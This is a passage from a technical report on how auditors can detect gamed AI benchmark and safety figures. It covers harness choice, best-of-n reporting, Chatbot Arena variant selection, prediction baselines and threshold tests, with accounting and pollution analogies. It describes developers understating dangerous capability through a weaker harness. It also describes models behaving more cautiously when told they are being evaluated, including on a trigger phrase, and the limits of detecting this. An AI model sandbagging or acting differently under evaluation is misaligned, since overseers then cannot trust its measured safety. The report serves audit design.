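The clearest harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games for AI agents. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses and reports the scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the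 Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, at different levels of reasoning effort. At the maximum level in both, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%, a gap of almost 36 points.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Either score can reasonably be defended. OpenAI argues that testers should use its settings because they match its products, while ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies.

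Readers easily lose track of which harness produced which score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9%, scored with the Provider Adapter harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, scored with the Standard one. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

These are capability scores, and OpenAI wanted them to be high. A developer that wanted a low score on a dangerous-capability test could choose the weaker harness and disclose that it had used it. An auditor who repeated the stated method would confirm the figure, although the model might be much more capable in the developer's own products.

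### Publishing the best of several runs

Because results vary with sampling noise, a developer can improve a figure without changing the method by repeating the evaluation and reporting the best run. The best of five independent runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean. On 500 fresh items at a success rate of 50%, one standard deviation is 2.24 points, so the best of five gains 2.6 points on average. At an attack success rate of 3.0% with 2,000 independent attempts, one standard deviation is only 0.38 points, and the lowest of five runs averages about 2.56%.

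The table uses the normal approximation. Its last column applies the design effect of 3.7 from the earlier example, where each run draws 200 new scenarios and makes 10 attempts at each.

| Runs to choose from | Average gain in standard deviations | 500 fresh items at 50% | 2,000 independent attempts at 3% | 2,000 attempts at 3%, new scenarios each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
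| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 points | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 points | 0.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5.0 points | 0.9 points | 1.6 points |

Reusing the same items reduces the gain from reporting the lowest of several runs, just as it reduces the noise in an auditor's re-run. If the developer repeats the same 200 scenarios, the lowest of five runs gains slightly under 0.4 points instead of 0.9. If the model always answers a given item the same way, every run produces the same figure and choosing the lowest gains nothing.

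Fresh runs by an auditor would average 3.0% again, so a re-run can in principle reveal that the reported figure was the best of five. With 2,000 independent attempts, however, the auditor would flag such a figure only about one time in five. Choosing among graders is even harder to expose, because an auditor who uses the same grader will reproduce the figure every time.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

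The best-known dispute over selected AI scores concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many variants there before releasing one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of its researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

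Singh and colleagues argue that this lets companies benefit from noise. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The researchers also simulated the gain from choosing among more variants, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

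LMArena, the site's operator, rejected much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes come in. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. LMArena also distinguishes choosing a variant that is truly better, which it considers a proper use of a benchmark, from choosing one that got a lucky score.

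The 17-point difference between the identical copies is compatible with chance, as LMArena says, because each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points. But a company can still gain from chance differences by publishing the higher score. If these are 95% margins, each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the best of 50 identical copies would gain around 24 points on average. LMArena's estimate of an 11-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 5, which would require more votes per variant. The size of the gain therefore depends mainly on how many votes each variant has when the company chooses.

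LMArena's distinction also matters for safety figures. A developer that tests ten versions of a model and releases the one that resists attacks best can honestly report a low attack success rate, except to the extent that luck lowered it. A developer that tests one version ten times can't honestly publish only the lowest result. Both developers publish one figure from ten runs, and only fresh tests of the released model can separate real improvement from luck.

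The tested model also has to be the released one. Willison (2025) quotes the site as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version it entered was customised to appeal to human voters. The site answered *The Leaderboard Illusion* by saying that it published scores only for models that companies released. Willison objected that this answer didn't address the paper's point. Such a rule doesn't stop a company from releasing whichever variant had the luckiest score.

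Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets companies test several unreleased variants and see the results privately. It marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived. The new votes replace the data the company used to choose which variant to release, which deals with lucky scores but doesn't reveal how many variants the company tried.

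### Fixing the method and disclosing the runs

A developer that chooses its method after seeing the results can always describe that method as the stated one, so the auditor can call the figure distorted only if the developer committed to a method beforehand. A useful commitment specifies the test items, the number of attempts and how they combine into one rate, the harness, the grader's version and instructions, how the developer will treat cheating and failed runs, and how many complete runs it will make.

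Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording most of these details, along with the rule for choosing among several responses. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report the grader's accuracy separately for each model and attack. They found that testers often can't correct a mismatch afterwards without detailed logs. For their own paper, Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs weren't enough.

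If the developer discloses every run, the auditor can average them, which removes the gain from picking the lowest and gives a more precise estimate. The average of five runs of 2,000 attempts each has a standard error of 0.17 points, compared with 0.38 for one run. The list of runs has to be complete, which the auditor can check only against the developer's records. Singh and colleagues propose that Chatbot Arena similarly publish all scores permanently and cap the number of private variants, for instance at three per company at a time.

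When several methods are defensible, a developer can publish results from all of them. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels each one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* similarly calls for reporting the spread of attack success rates across the variants tested. The published range gives the auditor an estimate of b, although it doesn't show which method is best.

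A fixed method also goes out of date. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in October 2026 the site replaced its rules for detecting failed commands by AI agents. The old rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and had missed errors that other commands concealed. The site switched to an AI grader and changed the scoring formula at the same time. A change like this can improve a measure, but it also makes old and new scores incomparable, so an auditor can't tell a real improvement from an effect of the new method unless someone scores the same cases both ways.

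### Scoring each item by its worst variant

Announcing the method in advance has another drawback, because the developer then knows exactly what to optimise. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem for platforms that recommend content. In the paper, a platform can show the same harmful post with a different caption, thumbnail or wording. An automatic detector gives some versions lower harm scores than others, so the platform can improve its average score by switching versions while users see just as much harm.

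The proposed remedy, the semantic envelope, requires the auditor to publish groups of variants that mean the same thing. Each variant then receives the highest harm score in its group, so switching between variants within a group no longer changes the result.

The paper's worked example has three harmful groups, each with an original and a disguised version. The detector scores the originals 0.95, 0.85 and 0.90 and the disguised versions 0.15, 0.10 and 0.12. The auditor accepts the platform if its average score is at most 0.20. Under the envelope, every harmful item scores at least 0.85. If a share H of what users see is harmful, the average score is at least 0.85 × H, so a platform that passes can have a harmful share of at most 0.20/0.85, or about 0.235.

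Without the envelope, a harmful item can score as low as 0.10. The same calculation then gives a ceiling of 0.20/0.10, or 2.0, which sets no limit because a share cannot exceed 1. The platform can pass while showing only disguised harmful items. Giving each variant its group's average score would also stop the switching, but the lowest harmful score would then be 0.475 and the ceiling 0.421.

The guarantee holds whatever the platform does within the published groups, but the evidence comes from synthetic catalogues of content, and the auditor must decide in advance which variants are equivalent. The guarantee fails if the detector misses every version of some harmful post. If the highest score in one harmful group is 0.05, the ceiling rises to 4. Grouping harmful and harmless items together also weakens the guarantee, because the platform can concentrate on the mislabelled ones.

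An auditor could adapt the idea to jailbreaks by counting a harmful request as answered if any agreed paraphrase of it succeeds. This would stop the developer from lowering its figure by testing only the wording its model handles best. But language models respond with some randomness, so each added paraphrase is another chance of success, and the rate would rise with the length of the list. Burnat and Davidson's analysis does not cover sampling error or new variants that the platform invents after the auditor publishes the groups.

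## Can an auditor predict what the figure should have been?

An auditor who can't test the model, or can't agree on a method with its developer, can still check whether the reported figure is plausible. The auditor can predict the figure from earlier versions of the model, its results on related tests or its size. This takes little effort, but current predictions typically miss by four points or more. Checking a single figure this way therefore reveals only distortions of about ten points or more, and a developer that knows the prediction can choose a figure that fits it.

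### Power from the prediction error

Suppose the auditor's predictions are right on average and miss by a standard deviation of s points. This error includes the sampling noise in the reported figure as well as the faults of the prediction. If the auditor flags figures that look too much better than predicted, the calculation is the same as for a re-run, with s in place of the standard error:

minimum detectable distortion = (1.645 + 0.842) × s ≈ 2.5 s

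If s is 4 points, the auditor can reliably detect only distortions of 10 points or more. Pooling several figures helps. If a developer shifts n figures by an average of d points and the prediction errors are independent, the average error has a standard deviation of s/√n, so the auditor needs

n = (2.487 × s / d)²

With s at 4 points, an average shift of 2 points takes about 25 figures and a shift of 1 point takes about 99.

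To catch the one-point distortion in the running example from a single figure, an auditor would need s to be about 0.4 points. Sampling noise in the developer's 2,000 attempts accounts for most of that, so the auditor's prediction could have an error of only about 0.2 points. The previous version of a model rarely predicts the new figure that closely. An auditor who expected Claude Opus 5 to match the prompt-injection rate of Opus 4.8 would have been off by 3.5 points.

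### Predicting from other benchmarks

An auditor can also use a model's scores on other tests to predict the figure. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Its method, BenchPress, describes each model by two numbers and each benchmark by two weights, and predicts a score by multiplying each number by the corresponding weight and adding the results. It works with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%. To fit the known scores, it adjusts the models' numbers while holding the benchmarks' weights fixed, then adjusts the weights while holding the numbers fixed, and repeats.

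The method's median error was 4.6 points on scores hidden from it. In the test closest to an auditor's position, it predicted scores for 27 newly released models from older data and five of each model's own scores, with a median error of 4.83 points.

If prediction errors follow a normal curve, a median error of 4.83 points corresponds to a standard deviation, s, of about 7.2 points, and the minimum detectable distortion is about 18 points. BenchPress also gives a 90% prediction interval for each score, which an auditor could use directly. If the scores outside the interval split evenly above and below it, about 5% of undistorted figures would fall outside on the favourable side.

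Log-odds are a fairer scale than percentage points for rates near zero, where even a poor prediction can't miss by many points. Near 50%, an error of 6.8 points, the equivalent of BenchPress's 4.6-point median error, is about 0.27 in log-odds. If predictions of attack success rates were equally good on that scale, an auditor expecting 3.0% could reliably flag a reported 1.5%, but still not a reported 2.0%. That assumption is generous, because most of the benchmarks in the collection measure abilities such as mathematics and coding, and safety seems harder to predict.

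*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone AI agents are to unsafe behaviour, found a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings for general ability. At that correlation, ability accounts for 1% of the variation in safety, and knowing a model's ability reduces the error in predicting its safety by half a percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet were both rated highly for ability, but Gemini was among the models most prone to unsafe behaviour, while Claude was much less prone to it than most.

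Other safety tests are better predictors if they measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so knowing one score removes a little over half of the spread in the other. But refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness, so an auditor could learn very little about a developer's attack success rate from its honesty scores. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer that reports very few failures of either kind is therefore reporting an unusual result, though it may have built a better model.

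Some of the prediction error comes from variation in the scores themselves and would remain even with a perfect predictor. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeat runs can differ by 1 to 3 points and that changing the harness can move a score by more than 5. They wanted to predict a model's approximate score so that users could decide whether a test was worth running. An error of 5 points is tolerable for that purpose, but an audit needs much more precision.

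### Item response theory

Benchmark averages throw away information about which questions a model got wrong. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses it by estimating the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat a language model as the test-taker and a safe response as a correct answer. The probability of a safe response is

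P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones. A model with θ = 1 answers a question with b = 0 safely 73% of the time if a is 1, and 95% of the time if a is 3. Adding the probabilities for all the questions gives the model's expected score.

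The auditor still needs an estimate of the model's ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated ability from short tests and used it to predict full scores for models they had left out when fitting the question parameters. With 25 questions, the typical error was 4.1 points for truthfulness, 4.7 for refusal strictness and 6.5 for harm that depends on context. With errors of this size, the smallest distortion an auditor could detect is roughly 10 to 16 points, depending on the measure. This method is a small re-run combined with a statistical model, because the auditor needs answers from the audited model. If that model behaves more cautiously during the audit, the prediction will be distorted too.

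Longer tests reduce the error but also remove most of the method's advantage over random selection. On three of the benchmarks, ten questions that the software chose one at a time, based on the model's previous answers, gave errors 18 to 34% lower than ten random ones. With 50 questions, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Item response theory therefore saves effort when a rough score is enough, but an auditor looking for a one-point shift needs a more precise score.

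Item response theory can spread out the scores of very safe models, but this doesn't make small distortions easier to detect, because it stretches the noise as well. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one set of 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% were nearly five units apart. A model that scores 99.9% on 1,000 prompts has given one unsafe answer, and a second would double its failure rate.

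Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used the fitted questions to look for suspicious behaviour. A person-fit test measures how probable a model's whole pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones looks suspicious even if its total score is ordinary. To try the test out, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied either to every question, only to the type of harm that the model handled worst, or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

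At a false alarm rate of 10%, twice the rate used here, the person-fit test flagged 90% of runs with extra caution on the weakest type of harm and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35% of runs where the model was more cautious throughout, because such a model resembles a safer one. Comparing ability on a 40-question test with the model's historical ability caught 84% of those runs.

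The detected shifts were large. Caution on every question raised ability by a median of 1.69 units, enough to raise the share of safe answers from 70% to 93% on a question with a discrimination of 1. Lowering an attack success rate from 3.0% to 2.0% is a shift of only 0.42 on the same scale. A distortion that small, spread evenly over the questions, would probably escape both tests. The researchers add that models trained to evade detection may be harder to catch than models that follow a cautious prompt.

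### Shared errors

An auditor with 99 figures can detect a one-point shift only if the prediction errors are independent, and they often won't be. A new training method can improve many results at once, and a developer's usual harness can favour its models on every test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite Burnham's analysis of a broad index of AI capability, which found a pattern specific to each company after accounting for general capability. If one developer's results are consistently better than predicted, an auditor can't tell from the scores whether the cause is such a pattern or gaming.

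If any two prediction errors have a correlation of c, the standard deviation of their average over n figures is

s × √((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

This is the same design effect that arises from repeated attempts at one scenario, but here it applies to whole figures. As n grows, the error approaches s√c instead of zero. The table gives the smallest detectable average shift when s is 4 points.

| Figures pooled | Independent errors | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.2 |
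|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 points | 9.9 points | 9.9 points |
| 25 | 2.0 points | 3.0 points | 4.8 points |
| 99 | 1.0 point | 2.4 points | 4.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |

If the figures' errors have a correlation of even 0.05, an auditor can't detect a two-point shift, however many figures are used. With a correlation of 0.2, going from 25 figures to 99 improves the result by only 0.3 points. Adding figures helps much less than finding ones whose errors have different causes, such as tests run by separate organisations with different harnesses.

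### Baselines that already contain gaming

Distortion in the figures used to fit a baseline also distorts its predictions. Suppose half of those figures are 2 points too favourable. The predictions are then 1 point too favourable on average, so a new figure with the same distortion looks only 1 point better than expected, and the auditor needs 99 independent figures to detect the distortion instead of 25. An undistorted figure looks 1 point worse than expected. If every figure has the same distortion, the auditor can't detect it by comparing figures with the baseline.

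The problem is worst when the auditor predicts from the same developer's earlier reports. A developer that has always left out a third of the successful attacks might report 2.2% for one model and 2.0% for the next, which looks like steady progress. If it then began counting them all, the jump to 3.0% would look suspicious even though the new figure was accurate.

When public sources disagree about a score, BenchPress uses the developer's release post or system card over an outside leaderboard, although Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that developers' own scores may be too favourable. This makes sense for filling gaps in a table, but an auditor should favour the outside leaderboard.

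Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected the answers themselves, under one set of settings, instead of using any reported figures. Covering 192 models and 5,255 questions this way takes up to a million responses, so a baseline built without developers' figures is no longer a low-effort alternative to testing, though many audits could share the work.

### When the developer knows the baseline

Even a precise and honest baseline stops working if the developer knows it. The proof by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues concerns online platforms that must show they treat two groups of users equally. The proof represents the auditor's prior knowledge as the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect the platform to use. The fairness rule defines a second set, containing every model that treats the groups equally. A platform passes if its answers are consistent with a model in both sets.

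The auditor's set of plausible models must overlap with the set of fair models, because otherwise the auditor would know before asking any questions that no plausible model is fair. The platform knows the fairness rule, so if it also knows the auditor's set, it can find a model in the overlap and give the auditor that model's answers while users still get the original model's. This argument holds for any number of questions, so a larger audit doesn't help.

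Suppose an auditor announces that it expects an attack success rate of 3.1% and will accept anything from 2.1% to 4.1%, while a regulator requires at most 2.5%. A developer whose true rate is 4% can satisfy both by reporting 2.3%.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose, as a remedy, a private set of questions with known answers, much like a large collection of canaries. The auditor accepts the platform as honest if the platform's answers disagree with the known ones less often than some threshold τ. A platform that can't see the known answers does best by changing as few of its own answers as it can while still appearing fair.

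The auditor's chance of catching the platform depends on how far the known answers are from satisfying the fairness rule, a distance the paper calls δ. If they already satisfy it, δ is zero and the auditor can't detect the change, because making the platform's answers fairer doesn't move them away from the known ones. If δ is as large as τ, detection is certain. Between these extremes, the chance depends on the ratio δ/τ and the number of questions, assuming all models within the threshold are equally likely.

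The threshold has to allow for ordinary model errors, and a platform can use that allowance to hide manipulation. In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, unmanipulated models disagreed with the known answers in roughly 10 to 20% of cases. Suppose the threshold τ is 20% and a platform's real model disagrees in 12% of cases. If the two groups are the same size, hiding a 15-point gap between them means changing 15% of the answers for one group, or 7.5% of all answers. Disagreement then rises to at most 19.5%, so the platform passes.

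Garcia Bourrée and colleagues applied four standard methods for making models fairer only to the answers that the auditor saw, which hid differences of 10 to 20 points between groups. They then set the threshold from the most accurate model they could train and increased the audit from 100 questions to 5,000. The amount a platform could hide fell to zero in only one of four settings, predicting whether a person in a photograph was smiling. That task is easy, so an honest platform's model makes few mistakes and the threshold can be tight. In the other settings, some unfairness stayed hidden however many questions the auditor asked.

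These experiments assume that the platform receives all the questions at once and recognises them as an audit, which is the worst case for the auditor. They also concern fairness, so the 10 to 20 points are not an estimate for attack success rates. But the dependence on honest variation applies to those rates too, because a dishonest developer can hide more when the auditor knows less about what an honest one would report.

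### Knowing the type of model

An auditor might know what type of model the platform uses without knowing the exact model, which helps if the type is simple. For example, if a model separates approved loan applicants from rejected ones with a straight line on a plot of two measurements, the auditor can locate the line with a few well-chosen queries near it and then work out nearly all the other decisions.

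*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) shows that this advantage disappears for very flexible models. In the paper's setting, the platform tells the auditor what type of model it uses and answers the auditor's questions truthfully. After the audit, it can switch to another model of the same type, as long as the new one gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. The auditor wants questions that leave as little room as possible for a harmful switch.

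If a type of model is flexible enough to produce any combination of answers, an auditor cannot use the answer to one question to predict the others. If the auditor asks 500 of 10,000 possible questions, the platform must keep those 500 answers but can change any of the other 9,500. No method of choosing questions is then better than choosing them at random. Godinot and colleagues prove that this also holds for models that can reproduce any set of answers with a limited number of errors. In their experiments on standard models for tabular data, more flexible models were easier to manipulate after an audit.

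The proofs cover yes-or-no decisions and measures such as the difference in approval rates between groups, so they don't apply directly to a language model's attack success rate. But large language models are extremely flexible, so knowing that a developer uses one is unlikely to help an auditor much. An auditor can still estimate a figure by random sampling, at the sample sizes worked out earlier. Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to seek access beyond questions and answers.

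### Expected accruals in accounting

Accounting researchers have used models for decades to predict what a company's accruals should be, and have tested these models by adding manipulation of known size to the data. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that has not yet come in or gone out as cash. A company can inflate its profit by recording sales early or expenses late, and either makes its accruals unusually high.

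Jones proposed the best-known model in 1991. With every term divided by the company's total assets in the previous year, it predicts

expected accruals = α₁ × (1 / previous assets) + α₂ × change in revenue + α₃ × property, plant and equipment

The researcher estimates the three coefficients from the company's data for other years and treats the gap between actual and expected accruals as possible manipulation. In 1995, Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney compared this model with four others, including one that predicts the same accruals as last year. They added artificial manipulation to the accounts of randomly chosen companies and counted how often each model detected it.

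*Earnings management*, a chapter in an accounting research textbook, repeats the test on 1,000 companies. Power was generally well under 50% when the manipulation was less than 10% of a company's assets. The size of the errors explains why. For the Jones model, the median standard error was 7.0% of assets, so by the formula used here the minimum detectable manipulation for a typical company is about 17% of assets. For a company with that standard error, the normal approximation gives these detection rates in a one-sided 5% test:

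| Manipulation as a share of assets | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 20% | 89% |

Real frauds can be far below that range. The textbook describes how Bausch & Lomb pushed contact lenses onto its distributors just before the end of 1993 and recorded them as sold. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, this overstated the company's profit by at least $17.6 million, or 11%. That was only 0.7% of the company's total assets the following year, which were about $2.46 billion. At the median standard error, the chance of flagging the overstatement would have been about 6%, barely above the false alarm rate.

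The Jones model also raised too many false alarms. On randomly chosen companies with no added manipulation, its tests flagged 7.8% for unusually high accruals and 9.4% for unusually low ones, when each rate should have been 5%. The simpler models stayed close to 5%. One likely reason is that the test estimated its prediction error from the years used to fit the model, and errors are larger for a new year. The same mistake is easy to make with AI benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues report errors of at most 4 points in their models' fit to each question, but an auditor needs the error on AI models not used in the fitting.

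Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney also found that all five models flagged too many companies with extreme results, since very good or very bad years change accruals for ordinary business reasons. If such a year shifts the expected value by one standard error, a test designed for 5% false alarms flags 26% of honest companies. Similarly, the figure for an AI model with a much better defence against attacks would look suspicious mainly because the baseline comes from models without that defence.

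*Performance Matched Discretionary Accrual Measures* recommends comparing each company with another that performed similarly, which largely cancels the effect of performance. But predictions for the comparison company also have errors. If those errors are independent and equally large, the standard error rises by about 41%, and the minimum detectable manipulation for the typical company rises from 17% to 24% of assets.

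## Can published figures show signs of gaming by themselves?

Published figures can show signs of gaming when many of them share a target. If developers push their results just past a limit, too many figures fall just on the good side of it and too few just on the other. An auditor needs about 153 figures close to the limit to detect a moderate excess, and even then can't tell which ones developers pushed past it. Gaming without a target, such as always leaving out a third of the successful attacks, doesn't create this excess.

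Researchers have used the figures alone to look for signs of gaming in company profits, pollution reports, published research and school exams. Better measurements later backed up the suspicions about pollution reports and exams.

### Too many figures just inside a limit

Suppose a regulator allows an attack success rate of at most 2.0%, and an auditor collects all the published figures within 0.25 percentage points of that limit. Models differ, and sampling noise moves each result up or down, so honest figures should be spread smoothly across the limit, with about half of those in this narrow band on each side. If developers move one in five of the figures that belong just above the limit to just below it, the split becomes 60/40.

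The sample-size formula for a re-run works here too, with 50% as the honest share and 60% as the distorted one:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 153

The auditor flags the set if 87 or more of the 153 figures are on the good side. The last column of the table assumes that one published figure in ten falls inside the band.

| Split in the band | Share of figures moved from the wrong side | Figures needed in the band | Figures needed in total |
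|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 10% | 617 | 6,170 |
| 60/40 | 20% | 153 | 1,530 |
| 70/30 | 40% | 37 | 370 |

A flag applies to the set of figures as a whole and can't identify which ones were moved. With a 60/40 split, about 92 of the 153 figures are on the good side, but only about 15 of those were moved. An auditor who accused the developer behind any one of those 92 figures would be wrong about five times out of six.

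The test also depends on how honest figures would split between the two sides of the limit. If most models score well below the limit, 55% of honest figures in the band might be on the good side, and an auditor who expected 50% would flag about a third of honest sets of figures. A narrower band reduces this error but contains fewer figures.

Finding enough comparable figures is even harder. The collection that Zeng and Papailiopoulos used to predict scores holds roughly 2,600 public results, but most measure ability rather than safety, with only about 19 per benchmark. Even if all 19 were close to a shared limit, an auditor could reliably detect only a split of about 80/20. To produce that split, developers would have to move three in five of the figures that fell on the wrong side of the limit. An auditor could pool different safety tests by measuring each figure's distance from its own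 limit, if the limits were known. But pooling many developers' figures would reveal a common practice, not which developers followed it.

A test for an excess of figures just under a limit would miss some gaming at any sample size. If every developer reported two-thirds of the successful attacks on its model, the whole distribution would shift downwards and stay smooth. Honest work can also produce an excess. A developer that improves its model's defences until the attack success rate drops below a 2.0% limit, and then stops, will often publish a figure just under that limit.

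### Company profits just above zero

In company accounts, the threshold is zero, because managers prefer a small profit to a small loss. *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997) found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits, and the same pattern for small decreases and increases in profit.

Researchers have disagreed about what causes the break. They usually divide profits by company size before comparing them, and some have argued that this scaling, or the choice of sample, creates it. Degiannakis and colleagues used a test that doesn't require choosing the width of the bands. They found no break in the part of profit that managers can't easily adjust, and concluded that managers were responsible. But separating that part from the rest usually takes an accrual model, with the large errors described earlier. Burgstahler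 and Chuk (2014) instead cite evidence that the strength of the break varies with the costs and benefits of reaching the benchmark.

Even if managers cause the break, they may have avoided a loss by changing what the company does rather than by falsifying its figures. Roychowdhury, in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, examined whether unusual activity at companies with small profits was an attempt to avoid a loss or a sensible response to business conditions. The results fitted the first explanation better, although Roychowdhury notes that earlier researchers had limited success in confirming it. A profit reached by changing the business is not distorted in the sense used here, but it adds to the same excess of small profits.

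### Air pollution reports in China

Chinese cities used to report their own air pollution every day, and officials' performance reviews depended partly on the number of "blue-sky days", when the national pollution index stayed below 100. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) uses confidential daily data for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. For each city, it compares how many reports fell just below and just above the limit for PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across.

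Officials can lower pollution by closing factories for a few days, which increases the number of accurate reports just below the limit. But they can't control the weather well enough to land exactly there, so the number of accurate reports should still change gradually across the limit. Ghanem and Zhang found a sharp drop at the limit in 61 cities, or 55% of those tested. With a 5% false alarm rate, five or six cities would have been flagged by chance alone. They found no comparable evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day counted as blue-sky.

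These tests had far more data than an auditor of AI figures could expect. Ten years of daily reports give up to about 3,650 figures per city, all compared with the same limit.

The scale used can also affect whether gaming shows up. The index converts concentrations at different rates in different ranges, so honest sulphur dioxide readings are three times as dense just above 100 on the index as just below it. That jump could hide under-reporting. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* had already used the index to find a break at 100 in 37 cities, but Ghanem and Zhang warn that using the index can bias the result, and they tested the concentrations instead.

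They also acknowledge that a city could avoid detection by subtracting a fixed amount from every report, but they consider this unlikely because the public is less likely to notice changes close to the limit. Later evidence suggests that under-reporting went well beyond the limit.

From 2012, the government connected monitoring stations to a system that sent their readings to the central authorities in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared reports from 654 stations in 123 cities before and after the switch. The equipment and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, but reported levels immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the later average. Satellite measurements showed no such jump. The earlier reports had therefore left out about a third of the pollution, the same proportion as the missing attacks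 in the running example. Adjusting only the days just over the limit couldn't have lowered the average that much.

Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the change separately for 74 cities and found a statistically significant increase in 33. The excess just below the limit was absent after automation. The two studies cover different years, so they don't show how many of the 61 flagged cities, or of the other cities, were under-reporting.

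A threshold test measures only distortion that moves a figure across the threshold. In *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) estimated that such distortion accounted for 4% to 16.8% of the blue-sky days Beijing reported each year.

Automation also made the reports more variable, raising the standard deviation of monthly PM10 levels by about 42%. Too little variation can be a warning sign even where there is no limit, as in the earlier example of five identical reports of 2.0%. If an AI developer smoothed its repeated results for one model as much as the Chinese reports were smoothed, an auditor would need about 29 results to notice.

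### Selective reporting of significant results

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. They may try several analyses until one qualifies, which is called p-hacking. A developer could do the same to support a claim that its new model resists attacks better than the last one.

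If there is no real effect, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Real effects make small values more common. In an honest collection of studies, p-values should therefore become steadily rarer as they increase from zero, or stay equally common, without a hump or a sudden break. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2019) proved this under general conditions in *Detecting p-hacking*. They also showed that, for common tests, there is a limit to how many very small p-values honest research can produce.

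In *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, the same researchers (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2022) used simulations to measure how often tests based on these rules catch p-hacking. Each simulated set had 5,000 p-values, and half of the simulated researchers p-hacked. Some p-hackers stopped as soon as they got a value below 0.05, while others tried every option and reported the smallest value. The table shows the power of the best of six tests when there was no real effect.

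| What the researchers could vary | Power if they stop below 0.05 | Power if they report the smallest value |
|---|---|---|
| Which other factors to control for | 70% | 5% |
| Which outside variables to use to isolate a cause | 95% | 14% |
| How far back in time errors can be related | 22% | 8% |
| How to group the data when estimating error | 24% | 5% |

A power of 5% is no better than the false alarm rate. Researchers who always report the smallest value shift the whole distribution towards zero but leave it smooth, so most of the tests have nothing to detect. A developer that always publishes the lowest of five attack success rates would similarly lower its figures without creating a break at any value.

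The simplest test compares the number of p-values in two narrow neighbouring bands near 0.05. In the first row of the table, it had just 8% power even against researchers who stopped once their p-value fell below 0.05, because their p-values didn't form a narrow spike there. It did better when each new analysis changed the p-value only slightly, reaching 22% in the third row.

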